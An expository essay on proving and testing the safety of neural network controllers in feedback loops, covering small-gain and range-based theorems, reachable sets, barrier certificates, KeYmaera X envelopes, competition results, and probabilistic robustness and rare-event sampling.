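More runs on the same test harness do not reduce the doubt about whether it can detect every type of failure. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the harness cannot detect a type of failure that occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The expected failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation target, however many failure-free hours the tester adds.

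Proofs can contain mistakes too, as Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so there was no measured error rate for proofs to compare with that of a test harness. Leaving the camera's errors out of the model also undermines a proof as easily as a test.

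## How a bound on the effect of disturbances is proved

Engineers can compute an upper bound on a loop's worst case in several ways. They can add up the largest effect past disturbances could have, track the set of states the loop can reach, or find a boundary that no allowed disturbance can push the state across. They can also prove that every controller in a family is safe and then check that the network belongs to that family.

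### Worst-case gain

The impulse response of a linear system is its reaction over time to a single push of size one. In the one-variable loop, it is 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on. The state at any time is the sum of the reactions to all earlier pushes, and the worst disturbance gives each push the sign that makes its contribution positive. If g[t] is the impulse response after t steps, the state therefore cannot exceed

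w_max·(|g[0]| + |g[1]| + |g[2]| + …).

The sum in brackets is the worst-case gain, which is 20 for this loop. In a system with several inputs and outputs, engineers add the sums for all the inputs to get a total for each output, then take the largest total.

The absolute values matter when a loop oscillates. If the factor in the one-variable loop were −0.95, a constant push of size 1 would never move the state further than 1 from zero, but a push of the same size that changed sign at every step would move it almost 20.

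A neural network is not linear and has no impulse response. Engineers can still cut the loop in two, with the linear plant on one side and the network on the other. Suppose that the network's push is never more than γ times the measurement. Write G_yw for the plant's gain from the disturbance w to the measurement y, and G_yu for its gain from the push u to y. The largest measurement Y then satisfies

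Y ≤ G_yw·w_max + G_yu·γ·Y, and so Y ≤ G_yw·w_max / (1 − γ·G_yu),

as long as γ·G_yu is below 1. Under this small-gain condition, a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop.

Dynamic uncertainty adds a second path around the loop, through the unknown block that turns the signal α into a correction δ. With Γ as the bound on that block, Wang and colleagues state the conditions as

β₁ = Γ·G_αδ < 1 and β₂ = γ·[G_yu + Γ·G_yδ·G_αu/(1 − β₁)] < 1.

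The first condition prevents the modelling error from amplifying itself through feedback. The second is the small-gain condition again, with an extra term for signals that pass through the unknown block.

The weak point is γ, a single ratio that has to describe the whole network. Many controllers react strongly to small deviations and then level off because the motor can push no harder. A ratio large enough for the steep part greatly overestimates the push for larger deviations.

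### Replacing the ratio with a range

Wang and colleagues avoid the ratio by working with ranges. Their theorem requires four limits, ȳ, ū, ᾱ and δ̄, that satisfy three conditions:

- Whenever the measurement is within ȳ, the network's push is within ū.
- As long as α has stayed within ᾱ, the correction is within δ̄.
- When the disturbance is within w_max, the push within ū and the correction within δ̄, the plant keeps the measurement within ȳ and α within ᾱ.

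For the measurement, the third condition is

G_yw·w_max + G_yu·ū + G_yδ·δ̄ ≤ ȳ,

and α has to satisfy a similar inequality. If all three conditions hold, every signal stays within its limit forever, and the state never exceeds G_xw·w_max + G_xu·ū + G_xδ·δ̄. The reason is that the loop starts at rest, inside all the limits. To get out, some signal would have to be the first to break its limit, and the three conditions rule this out while the other signals are still within theirs.

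The theorem does not require the network's output to be continuous, so it also covers a controller that can only choose among a few fixed pushes. Wang and colleagues prove that the theorem succeeds whenever the small-gain method does, and on the cart and pole it certified disturbances up to 5.3 times as large. It guarantees that the signals stay bounded, but not that the pole would settle upright if the disturbance stopped.

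An algorithm searches for the limits by repeated guessing:

1. Start by guessing that the measurement and α are both zero.
2. Bound the network's push over all measurements within the guess, and bound the correction using |δ| ≤ Γ·|α|.
3. Calculate the largest state, measurement and α that the plant could then produce.
4. If the state, measurement or push exceeds the limit that the engineer has set, stop without a proof.
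5. If the new measurement and α fit inside the guess, stop with a proof.
6. Otherwise, enlarge the new values by one part in a million, use them as the next guess and return to step 2. Give up after 200 rounds.

As a small example of the algorithm, let the plant follow x[t+1] = 0.9·x[t] + u[t] + w[t], with disturbances of up to 0.5. The controller measures x exactly and pushes back by a fifth of the deviation, up to a limit of 0.3. The plant's gain is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and γ is 0.2. Their product is 2, which is too large for the small-gain method. The algorithm starts with a bound of zero on the state, which allows no push, and calculates that the disturbance alone could take the state to 5. Over that range the push can reach 0.3, which raises the bound to 10·(0.5 + 0.3) = 8. Over the range up to 8 the push is still at most 0.3, so the bound stays at 8 and the state can never exceed it.

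This calculation treats the push as if it could act in the worst direction, although the controller always pushes back towards zero. For an unstable plant such as the cart and pole, the problem is more serious. Without a controller the pole falls, so the plant's gains are infinite and the method cannot start. Wang and colleagues therefore split the network's output into a linear part and a remainder,

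u = K₀·y + π₀(y),

and count the linear part as belonging to the plant. K₀ can be the slope of the network's output at zero, or the average of an upper and a lower slope over a range of measurements. In the example, a K₀ of −0.2 lowers the plant's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 and its gain to about 3.3. The remainder is zero until the deviation reaches 1.5. The algorithm now closes in on a limit of 2, and this is the true worst case, because a constant disturbance of 0.5 brings the state as close to 2 as one likes.

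The method takes little computation, since each round needs only the plant's gains and a bound on the network's output. Wang and colleagues applied it to a three-layer network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The method's main restriction is that the plant model must be linear. Any nonlinearity in the real plant must go into the uncertainty block, where a larger Γ makes the conditions harder to meet.

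A similar sum can help engineers design a network with a guarantee from the start. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to copy a controller that plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. Like Cosner and colleagues, they treat the copying error as a disturbance, here of size at most ε. After n steps, it can have moved the state by at most

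(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1) · L_u·ε,

where L_x is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states and L_u is the corresponding figure for two pushes. The original controller plans with state limits tightened by this amount, so the copy stays within the real limits. The method avoids statistical checks on the copy: the bound on ε comes from how densely the training data cover the state space and how fast the two controllers' outputs can change between data points. Planning far ahead is expensive if L_x exceeds 1. At L_x = 1.1, the factor in front of L_u·ε is about 16 after 10 steps and more than 1,100 after 50. Alsmeier and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

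### Bounding a network's output

Step 2 of the algorithm requires the largest push the network can produce over a whole range of measurements. Trying many measurements is not enough to find it, because the largest push might occur at a measurement between those tried. These networks are usually built from ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

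The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, in which a program carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. Take a network with one input y between −1 and 1 and the output

u = ReLU(y + 1) − 2·ReLU(y).

As y increases, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The first term and twice the second both lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. This is four times too wide because the calculation bounds the two terms separately, even though both neurons receive the same y.

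Linear relaxation keeps track of that connection by carrying straight lines through the network in place of numbers. If a neuron's input z lies between l and h, with l negative and h positive, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h·(z − l)/(h − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. The upper line for the second neuron shows that u never falls below 0. With a = 0 the lower line gives u ≤ 2, and with a = ½ it gives u ≤ 1, which is exact. Every slope yields a valid bound, so a program can adjust thousands of slopes to find a tight one without risking an error in the proof.

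In larger networks, even the best slopes can leave the bound too loose to prove the property. A program can then use branch and bound. It splits the input range in two, or splits one neuron's input into positive and negative cases, and bounds each part separately. In the example, splitting at y = 0 makes both halves straight lines, which gives the exact range of 0 to 1 without adjusting any slopes. The program sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample.

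Graphics cards can process many parts at once, but the number of parts can double with every split. Only neurons whose input can change sign within the range need splitting, and there may be few of them. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) found only seven in a network of 500 neurons when they first bounded the path of a simple model vehicle. There are usually many more over the full range of possible inputs.

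### Reachable sets

Bounds on the network's output also make it possible to follow a nonlinear plant through time. The loop moves by the rule

x[t+1] = x[t] + (F(x[t]) + B·u(x[t]) + w[t])·Δt,

where F describes how the plant moves by itself, B how the push acts on it, and Δt the length of a step. The program starts with the set of possible starting states and computes a set that contains every state that could follow under any allowed disturbance. It repeats this for the required number of steps. If none of the sets touches the unsafe states, the loop is safe for that length of time. If one does, the result is inconclusive.

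In the one-variable loop, if the state is within a distance a of zero, the next state is within 0.95·a + w_max, and repeating this step gives the same sum as the impulse response. With more variables, the bound also depends on the shape of the set used to contain the states. A box, with one interval per variable, takes the least computation, but computing a new box at every step discards any relationship between the variables. The bound is tighter if each later state is written as a linear function of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, as linear relaxation does inside a network.

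Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett's program, CLIPPER, treats the network and the plant in the same way. It bounds the nonlinear terms in F from above and below with flat surfaces, joins these to the bounds on the network, and applies branch and bound to the whole chain of steps. It can split the range of a state halfway through the run as well as at the start, which made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems for the same number of splits. It can also split neurons, but never did so on the standard test problems, where most of the looseness came from the plant.

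The calculation can also run backwards from the unsafe set. The program finds every state that some allowed disturbance can move into that set, then every state that could lead to one of those, and so on. If none of these is a starting state, the loop is safe. At a disturbance size of 0.6, the one-variable loop can pass its limit of 10 in one step from any state beyond 9.89, and in two steps from any state beyond 9.78. After 35 steps backwards, the dangerous set covers every starting state. At a size of 0.5, the first step back leaves the threshold at 10, so the dangerous set never grows and the proof holds for unlimited time.

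Running backwards through a network is harder, because a program can evaluate a network only forwards and has to search for inputs that lead to a given output. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore compute most steps forwards and only the last few backwards. The proof succeeds if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set does not overlap the backward sets. For a vehicle with four state variables, they ran 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. With the largest of their three networks, this cut the time to prove that the vehicle avoids the unsafe states from 2,928 seconds to 409. On an easier problem, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, the backward steps took more time than they saved.

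Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the classical form of the backward calculation, gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let l(x) be the safety margin of state x, positive when the state is safe and zero or negative when it has failed. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the worst allowed disturbance could ever bring about from x. For a loop with a fixed controller,

V(x) = min{ l(x), min over |w| ≤ w_max of V(f(x, w)) },

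where f(x, w) is the next state. A program starts with V = l and applies the rule over and over until the values stop changing. The loop is safe from every state whose final value is positive.

A computer has to store V on a grid of points, and that can undermine the proof. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that ordinary grid solvers become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero, and that at any nonzero spacing they may label an unsafe state safe. Their method computes a guaranteed lower bound on V. For each grid cell, it calculates where the centre goes in one step and draws a region around that point large enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell. It then uses the worst value in that region, and splits the cells that remain undecided.

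Tabbara and colleagues tested this on systems with up to five state variables, a control input and no disturbance. The main computational burden is the grid. With 100 divisions per variable, it has 10,000 cells for two variables, 10 billion for five and 10²⁴ for twelve.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the loop through time. It is a function h of the state, of the same kind as the one in input-to-state safety, and it has to meet three conditions:

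- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x, w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance with |w| ≤ w_max.

The loop starts in the region where h is at least zero, and no single step can take it out of that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the one-variable loop, h(x) = 10 − |x| works. If |x| is at most 10, the next value of h is at least 10 − 9.5 − w_max, which is zero or more when w_max is at most 0.5.

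Checking a given function is much easier than finding one. For plants whose equations are polynomials, an optimisation program can search for a polynomial h, but this becomes slow as the number of variables grows. Researchers now often train a second neural network as h. A trained function may satisfy the conditions at every training point and violate them in between, so it still needs a proof that the conditions hold between those points too.

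Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, make the proof part of the training. They divide the state space into cells and use interval arithmetic to bound how far the function could violate each condition anywhere in a cell. They then train the function to reduce the total of these bounds, splitting the worst cells along the way. When the total reaches zero, every condition holds everywhere and no further verification is needed. The same process can also train the controller, steering it towards behaviour that the method can certify.

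Their certificate is for systems with unbounded random noise, so it bounds the probability of failure but doesn't guarantee safety under every disturbance. It is a function V that must be at least 0 everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe states, and its expected value must fall over time until the system reaches its goal. The probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β. To lower the bound on failure to one in a billion, V would have to be at least a billion on the unsafe states while staying at most 1 on the starting states.

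Dividing the space into cells limits the method to about five state variables. For larger systems, Kong and colleagues train the function on random samples, and they have handled ten variables. Their guarantee is statistical. It establishes with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. A system that enters that part has no guarantee, so the method still has the limits of sampling that the certificate was supposed to remove.

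### Proving an envelope and checking the network against it

The fourth method uses the fact that control engineers often know which actions are safe in a given situation, even if they do not know which is best. An engineer writes a control envelope, which is a rule for which actions are allowed in each state, and proves that every controller satisfying the rule is safe. A program then checks that the network satisfies it.

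For the first part, the engineer can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a controller's decisions with continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p and must stay where p is positive. Its controller can set any velocity v and acts at least once every T seconds. The envelope allows a velocity only if

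p + T·v > 0,

so that the car cannot reach zero before the controller acts again. At 2 metres with T at half a second, for instance, the car may move towards zero at anything below 4 metres per second. The condition p > 0 is an invariant: if it holds before a round of control and motion, it holds afterwards. By induction, it holds forever. KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking such proofs, confirms the argument for all values of T and all permitted choices of v at once.

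The second part is the work of VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It turns the envelope into a question about the network alone. For a network π that reads p and sets the velocity, the question is whether

p > 0 implies p + T·π(p) > 0

for every p. If no input violates this, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network, again for unlimited time. The plant's motion no longer appears in the question, since the logical proof has already dealt with it.

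Real envelopes produce harder questions because they contain squared terms and many alternative cases, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the curves with straight-line approximations, passes the simpler questions to an ordinary verifier, and checks every apparent counterexample against the exact condition. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, their program needed 19,000 questions, where splitting up the cases naively could have produced up to 39 trillion.

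That system is the kind that Julian and Kochenderfer studied, with a separate network of 270 ReLU neurons for each piece of advice the pilot could have received last. Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight networks safe against an aircraft in level flight, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of bad inputs. In one case, a pilot who had been climbing received advice to descend sharply and came too close to the other aircraft six seconds later. The analysis covers every state from which the envelope guarantees a safe outcome, including some that an ordinary encounter might never reach, so it is stricter than a reachable-set calculation from a fixed starting set.

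Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well on average in simulation, and only verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car on a single-lane highway. The disturbance is the car in front, which may brake or accelerate at any time within its physical limits. Let b be the weakest full braking that the controlled car can rely on, B the hardest braking of the car in front, and L the length of a car. The controlled car, at position x_e and speed v_e, can always avoid a collision by braking as long as

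x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B),

where x_o and v_o are the position and speed of the car in front. Both sides describe where the cars would come to rest. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b at 4 and B at 8 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed 56 metres plus a car's length. To go on at the same speed for another second before the next decision, the car needs 30 metres more.

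The networks in this study choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Prebet and colleagues trained two of them, and neither passed verification. In the simulator's default setting, they counted 538 crashes with the first network and 4,852 with the second. The verifier took 3.6 hours for the first and 1.9 hours for the second, and it listed every region of inputs in which the network breaks the envelope. An engineer can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

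This method requires experts to find an envelope and an invariant, and if the envelope is narrow, the method will reject some networks that are safe. Established fields such as collision avoidance already have suitable envelopes, but for a new kind of machine, finding one may be most of the work.

### What is within reach in 2026

The best recent comparison of tools for closed loops with neural networks uses the 2025 problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from nine systems, which they converted to discrete time steps. CLIPPER handled ten problems. It proved the requirement in six and computed the reachable sets in the other four, where the requirement is false. CORA was next, with eight. A selection of CLIPPER's results shows the sizes involved.

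| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 865 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | Requirement false; sets computed in 15 seconds |
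| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Inconclusive |

Progress has been fast. Two older tools, which translate the whole loop into one large optimisation problem, took more than an hour and more than four hours on the unicycle. But none of the six tools could prove anything about the quadrotor. All six also failed on the docking problem, which has only four state variables and linear equations of motion, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

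The number of neurons does not reliably predict how long a proof takes either. In the FABRIC experiments, Akinwande and colleagues trained each controller in three sizes. For the attitude problem, which has six state variables, the largest network had four times as many neurons as the smallest, but proving that it avoids the unsafe states took only 5% longer. That proof took over an hour for a run of ten steps.

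The airplane result covers only two seconds and the cruise control result only five, whereas a flight takes hours. The evidence for unlimited time comes from smaller networks. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that related methods had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings, while their own work reached 270. Verifiers that study a network by itself can sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they check only a tiny region around a given input, and a controller has to be safe over its whole operating range.

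The competition problems also provide little evidence about disturbances, because their difficulty comes mostly from the range of possible starting states. Among the nine systems, only the unicycle's description includes a disturbance that continues during the run, and it is an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. A proof that the cruise control works from every listed starting state certifies it only for a disturbance level of zero. To raise that level, engineers would have to repeat the calculation with a disturbance at every step, which makes every computed set of states larger.

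Controllers that work from camera images are even harder to verify. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system with only two state variables, distance and speed, in which a second network generates the image the camera would see. Earlier researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and could neither prove safety nor find a crash in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells, partly with an argument about drag that did not involve the network. After 120 hours on a high-end graphics card, the other 2,752 remained undecided.

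## The case for simulation and a small accepted risk

Supporters of simulation think that a proof against every allowed disturbance is too strict a requirement. A good controller can fail verification, or a program like CLIPPER can run for days without reaching a result, because of a pattern of gusts that would arise once in the age of the universe. Since a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour already allows some risk of failure, supporters would estimate the risk by simulation and keep it below the limit.

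### What a small risk buys

Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo (1997), in *Radially truncated uniform distributions for probabilistic robustness of control systems*, measure how much more uncertainty a system can tolerate if a small risk of failure is accepted. Let r be the furthest that the uncertain quantities may stray from their expected values. The probabilistic robustness margin R(ε) is the largest r at which the probability of failure is at most ε under every distribution in a stated class. When ε is zero, R is in effect the largest r at which the system cannot fail, which a proof approaches from below. R increases as ε increases.

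The definition uses a whole class of distributions because nobody knows the real one. In the 1997 version, deviations are equally likely in every direction, and large deviations are never more likely than small ones. *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002) also treats parameters that vary independently of each other. It gives the example of a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads. The factory is as likely to overshoot that value as to undershoot it, and more likely to miss by a little than by a lot.

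The worst distribution in such a class is a uniform one, under which every value in some range is equally likely. The density of one parameter can be drawn as a symmetrical hill and cut into thin horizontal slices. Each slice is a uniform distribution centred on the nominal value, narrow near the top and wide near the base. The failure probability for the whole hill is a weighted average of the failure probabilities for the slices, so at least one slice has a failure probability equal to or higher than the hill's.

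The uniform distribution may cover the full range or only part of it. If the safe set is symmetric and also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, covering the full range gives the highest failure probability. *The uniform distribution* (1997), an earlier paper by Barmish and Lagoa, proves this result for a standard stability problem. A tester can then draw from that one distribution, and its failure probability is an upper limit for the whole class of distributions.

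The one-variable loop meets these conditions if the disturbance at each step counts as a separate parameter. Without accepting any risk, the loop tolerates disturbances up to size 0.5. With uniform draws, the probability that the state is past its limit of 10 at any given step is 10⁻⁹ at a disturbance size of about 0.97 and 10⁻⁴ at about 1.4. Accepting a risk of one in a billion per step therefore nearly doubles the disturbance that the loop tolerates, and the engineer needs to know very little about the distribution. But the class contains only disturbances that are independent between steps, so it leaves out a random push held for 100 steps, which can make the loop fail at a size of 0.6.

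Lagoa and Barmish report similar gains for harder problems. In one, 12 uncertain coefficients determine whether a lightly damped loop is stable. A classical theorem guarantees stability as long as no coefficient deviates by 0.021 or more. They allowed deviations of up to 0.03, about 40% more, and estimated the probability of stability at 0.9995 from 100,000 uniform draws. That estimate alone does not bound the probability for other distributions, because the set of stable coefficients need not be convex. They therefore replaced that set with a smaller one that is convex and symmetric, and found a probability of at least 0.9969 for every distribution in the class. A different method raised this bound to 0.9994. In a data-fitting problem with 15 uncertain numbers, they exceeded the classical margin by about 60% at a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000.

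They explain these results by comparing the failure regions to icicles. With many uncertain parameters, failures often lie in thin spikes that point towards the nominal values. A worst-case margin has to stop at the tip of the nearest spike, but the spikes fill so little of the space that a random draw seldom lands in one. In the one-variable loop, the spike consists of sequences that push hard in the same direction for dozens of steps.

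The uniform distribution is not always a cautious choice, however. Lagoa and Barmish also analyse a circuit with two uncertain capacitors whose output must not exceed 96.3 volts. The chance of meeting the limit was 69% with uniform draws over the full range, but 49% under the worst distribution in the class, which is uniform over a much narrower range. The simple rule does not apply to a safe set of this shape, so they had to search for the worst pair of widths. They could try a grid of values for two parameters, but this becomes impractical when there are many.

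The smallest risk in these examples is also about 10⁻⁴, a hundred thousand times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹. The margin is still well defined at 10⁻⁹, but estimating it requires a formula or a very large number of runs.

### When the guarantee covers too little

A stronger version of the argument is that a design with a worst-case guarantee can be more dangerous than one that accepts a small risk. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, note that every such guarantee assumes a limited set of conditions, which they model as a box of parameter values, and that the real values may fall outside it. For a broad family of linear loops, they prove that for any finite box a controller can handle, some parameter value outside it makes the loop unstable.

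Sometimes no finite box of parameter values is large enough to cover every case. For example, when a tank drains through an outlet, one coefficient in the linearised model is inversely proportional to the square root of the liquid's height. The coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so any bounded range for it leaves out the lowest heights.

The risk of a controller with a worst-case guarantee is

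P(outside the box) · P(failure, given outside),

while a controller that accepts some failures inside the box has the risk

P(inside) · P(failure, given inside) + P(outside) · P(failure, given outside).

The second expression has an extra term but isn't necessarily larger. A designer who works only on the inside of the box has no reason to consider what happens just beyond its edge, so the probability of failure there may be close to one. If the other controller fails less often outside the box, its total risk can be lower.

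Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a plant that follows

dy/dt = p·y + q·u,

where y is the output and u the push. The number p sets how fast the plant grows or decays by itself, and q sets how strongly it responds. Both are uncertain and follow normal distributions. The worst-case controller reacts to the output with a lag, while the risk-accepting one reacts at once, in simple proportion.

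| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| p: mean and standard deviation | −10 and 10 | −10 and 20 |
| q: mean and standard deviation | 20 and 5 | 50 and 10 |
| Distance from centre to edge of the box | 17 | 49 |
| Probability that p and q lie in the box | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Worst-case controller: stable if | p < 10 and p < 3q | p < 40 and p < 100q |
| Worst-case controller: probability of instability | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 6.2 × 10⁻³ |
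| Risk-accepting controller: stable if | p < 2q | p < 10q |
| Risk-accepting controller: unstable share of the box | 0.02% | 0.44% |
| Risk-accepting controller: probability of instability | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 112 | about 22,000 |

In the first case, the worst-case controller is stable everywhere in the box, where p never exceeds 7. But it always fails once p reaches 10, which is only two standard deviations above the mean. The risk-accepting controller fails in one small corner of the box, where p is high and q is low. This combination is rare because p and q vary independently.

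Defenders of proof can fairly reply that the boxes left out 9% and 1% of the possible plants, so neither guarantee could support a claim of 10⁻⁹. A box that p and q fall outside less than once in a billion times must extend about six standard deviations from the centre, and neither controller is stable throughout a box of that size. The risk-accepting controller also misses the target, by a factor of about 200,000 in the first case and 300 in the second.

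The shape of the boxes also matters, because they extend equally far in p and q although p varies twice as widely. With each side measured in standard deviations instead, the worst-case controller is stable up to 2 standard deviations in the first case and 2.5 in the second, while the risk-accepting controller is stable up to 2.5 and 4.25. A worst-case analysis using a box that fitted the data would therefore have led to the same choice of controller as the probabilities, so the examples are better evidence against carelessly chosen boxes than against guarantees.

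This reply does not answer one part of the argument. Anyone who claims a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ based on a proof also claims that conditions leave the assumed set less than once in a billion times, or that failures there are rare enough to keep the total risk that low. The proof cannot establish this, and neither can a bound estimated from a modest amount of hardware data. Simulation has the same weakness, since Chen and colleagues could calculate a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ only because they knew that p and q followed normal distributions far into the tails.

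In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006), the same researchers warn against relying on a single margin of either kind, because a designer rarely knows how likely the real parameters are to fall within a box of a given size. They recommend plotting the probability of meeting the requirement against a wide range of box sizes. In the second case, the classical margins are 49.6 for the worst-case controller and 46.4 for the other, but the curves suggest that the controller with the smaller margin may be more robust.

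Such a curve takes less computation than it might seem, because a draw from a large box that lands in a smaller one can be used for both. With 1,800 uncertain numbers and a tenfold range of box sizes, an evenly spaced grid that keeps the error below 10⁻⁵ needs about 3.2 billion sizes. Reusing the draws reduces the average work to that of sampling fewer than 4,150 sizes separately.

### Reaching rare failures

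Plain simulation is slow at low failure rates because nearly every run is uneventful. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If f is the real density of the disturbance and g the density that the tester uses, each failing run at x counts not as one failure but as

f(x)/g(x)

failures. The average over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, is then correct in the long run for any g that can produce every failure.

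An example with one random number shows how many draws this can save. Suppose a system fails when Z, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 6. The probability of failure is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the aviation figure. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% by drawing from the real distribution takes about 100 failures, and so about 10¹¹ draws.

Now let the tester draw from a normal distribution centred at 6. Half of all draws fail, and a failing draw at z has the weight

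e^(18 − 6z).

The weight is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at z = 6 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at z = 7. Despite this variation, about 700 draws are enough for the same 10% error, which reduces the number of draws by a factor of about 150 million.

Deliberately sampling failures is the best answer to the calculation that testing would take hundreds of thousands of years, because that calculation assumes the tester waits for failures to turn up. If the tester knows where failures lie and samples there, the required number of runs need not grow in proportion to the rarity of the failure. In the one-variable loop, the tester can learn this from the impulse response. The most likely failures come from pushing in the same direction for many steps, so the tester should shift the whole sequence of pushes in that direction.

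### The failures that the sampler misses

That loop can also fail in the other direction, as a pole can fall left or right. Suppose the system fails when Z is above 6 or below −6, so the true failure probability is now 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. The sampler centred at 6 can find the second region only by drawing a value at least 12 standard deviations from its centre, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³³ per draw. After 700 draws, the tester reports 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, half the true value, with an error bar of about 10%.

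More draws narrow the error bar but leave the estimate wrong. The method is still correct on average, because a single draw at −6 would have a weight of about 3 × 10²³, which would more than make up for the missing failures. But a tester who never sees such a draw has no warning that one is possible. The error can also be much larger than a factor of two. If the second region began at −5 instead of −6, the true probability would be 290 times the reported one.

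The problem is easy to fix when both regions are known. Drawing half the samples from a normal distribution centred at 6 and half from one centred at −6 again gives a 10% error with about 700 draws. But when a neural network controller has hundreds of random inputs, finding every such region is hard.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general form of this example. As failures become rarer, the one-sided sampler's true relative error grows exponentially, but the estimate from a test of any practical size still converges to the probability of the first region alone, with an observed error that looks acceptable. The paper then shows that popular automatic methods fail in the same way on a problem with two random inputs and two separate places where failures are most likely. The total failure probability in that problem is as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴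 at one setting.

One of these methods, cross-entropy, shifts the sampling distribution step by step towards the failures found so far. With a single normal distribution, it found only one of the two places where failures occur, and its estimate of the failure probability was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was below 5% for most settings. Adaptive multilevel splitting keeps the runs that come closest to failure and starts new runs from them. Its estimates were 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two normal distributions performed well, but a tester would have to know that two are needed.

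Arief and colleagues propose a method called Deep-PrAE, which aims for an upper bound on the failure probability in place of an estimate. It relies on an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity: if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination that is at least as extreme in every component. The method works as follows:

1. Run simulations near the failures, using any existing search method, and label each run safe or failed.
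2. For every safe run, mark all milder combinations as safe too. By the assumption, none of them can fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failed runs, then adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe lies within the marked area.
4. Treat all other combinations as failures, and use an optimisation program to find each place where such a failure is most likely.
5. Sample around all of these places at once and add up the weighted results.

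Step 4 counts some safe combinations as failures but misses no real failures. The result is therefore an upper bound, apart from a sampling error of known size. The bound still holds if the network is badly trained, though it is looser. The method is much like a proof whose approximation can err only on the safe side, and it is similarly conservative.

Another test of the method used a simulated car that follows another for a minute while the leader changes its acceleration at random every four seconds. At one setting, about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds of computing were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸. Plain simulation would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

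The bound's validity depends on the assumption, which holds in the one-variable loop for disturbances that all push the same way, since adding to any of them moves the state further. In a loop that oscillates, an extra push can cancel an earlier one, so a more extreme sequence may be safer. Arief and colleagues describe their own driving problem as close to monotonic, so the certificate does not strictly apply to it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, adds that the tester may treat the controller as a black box but must know the distribution of the inputs.

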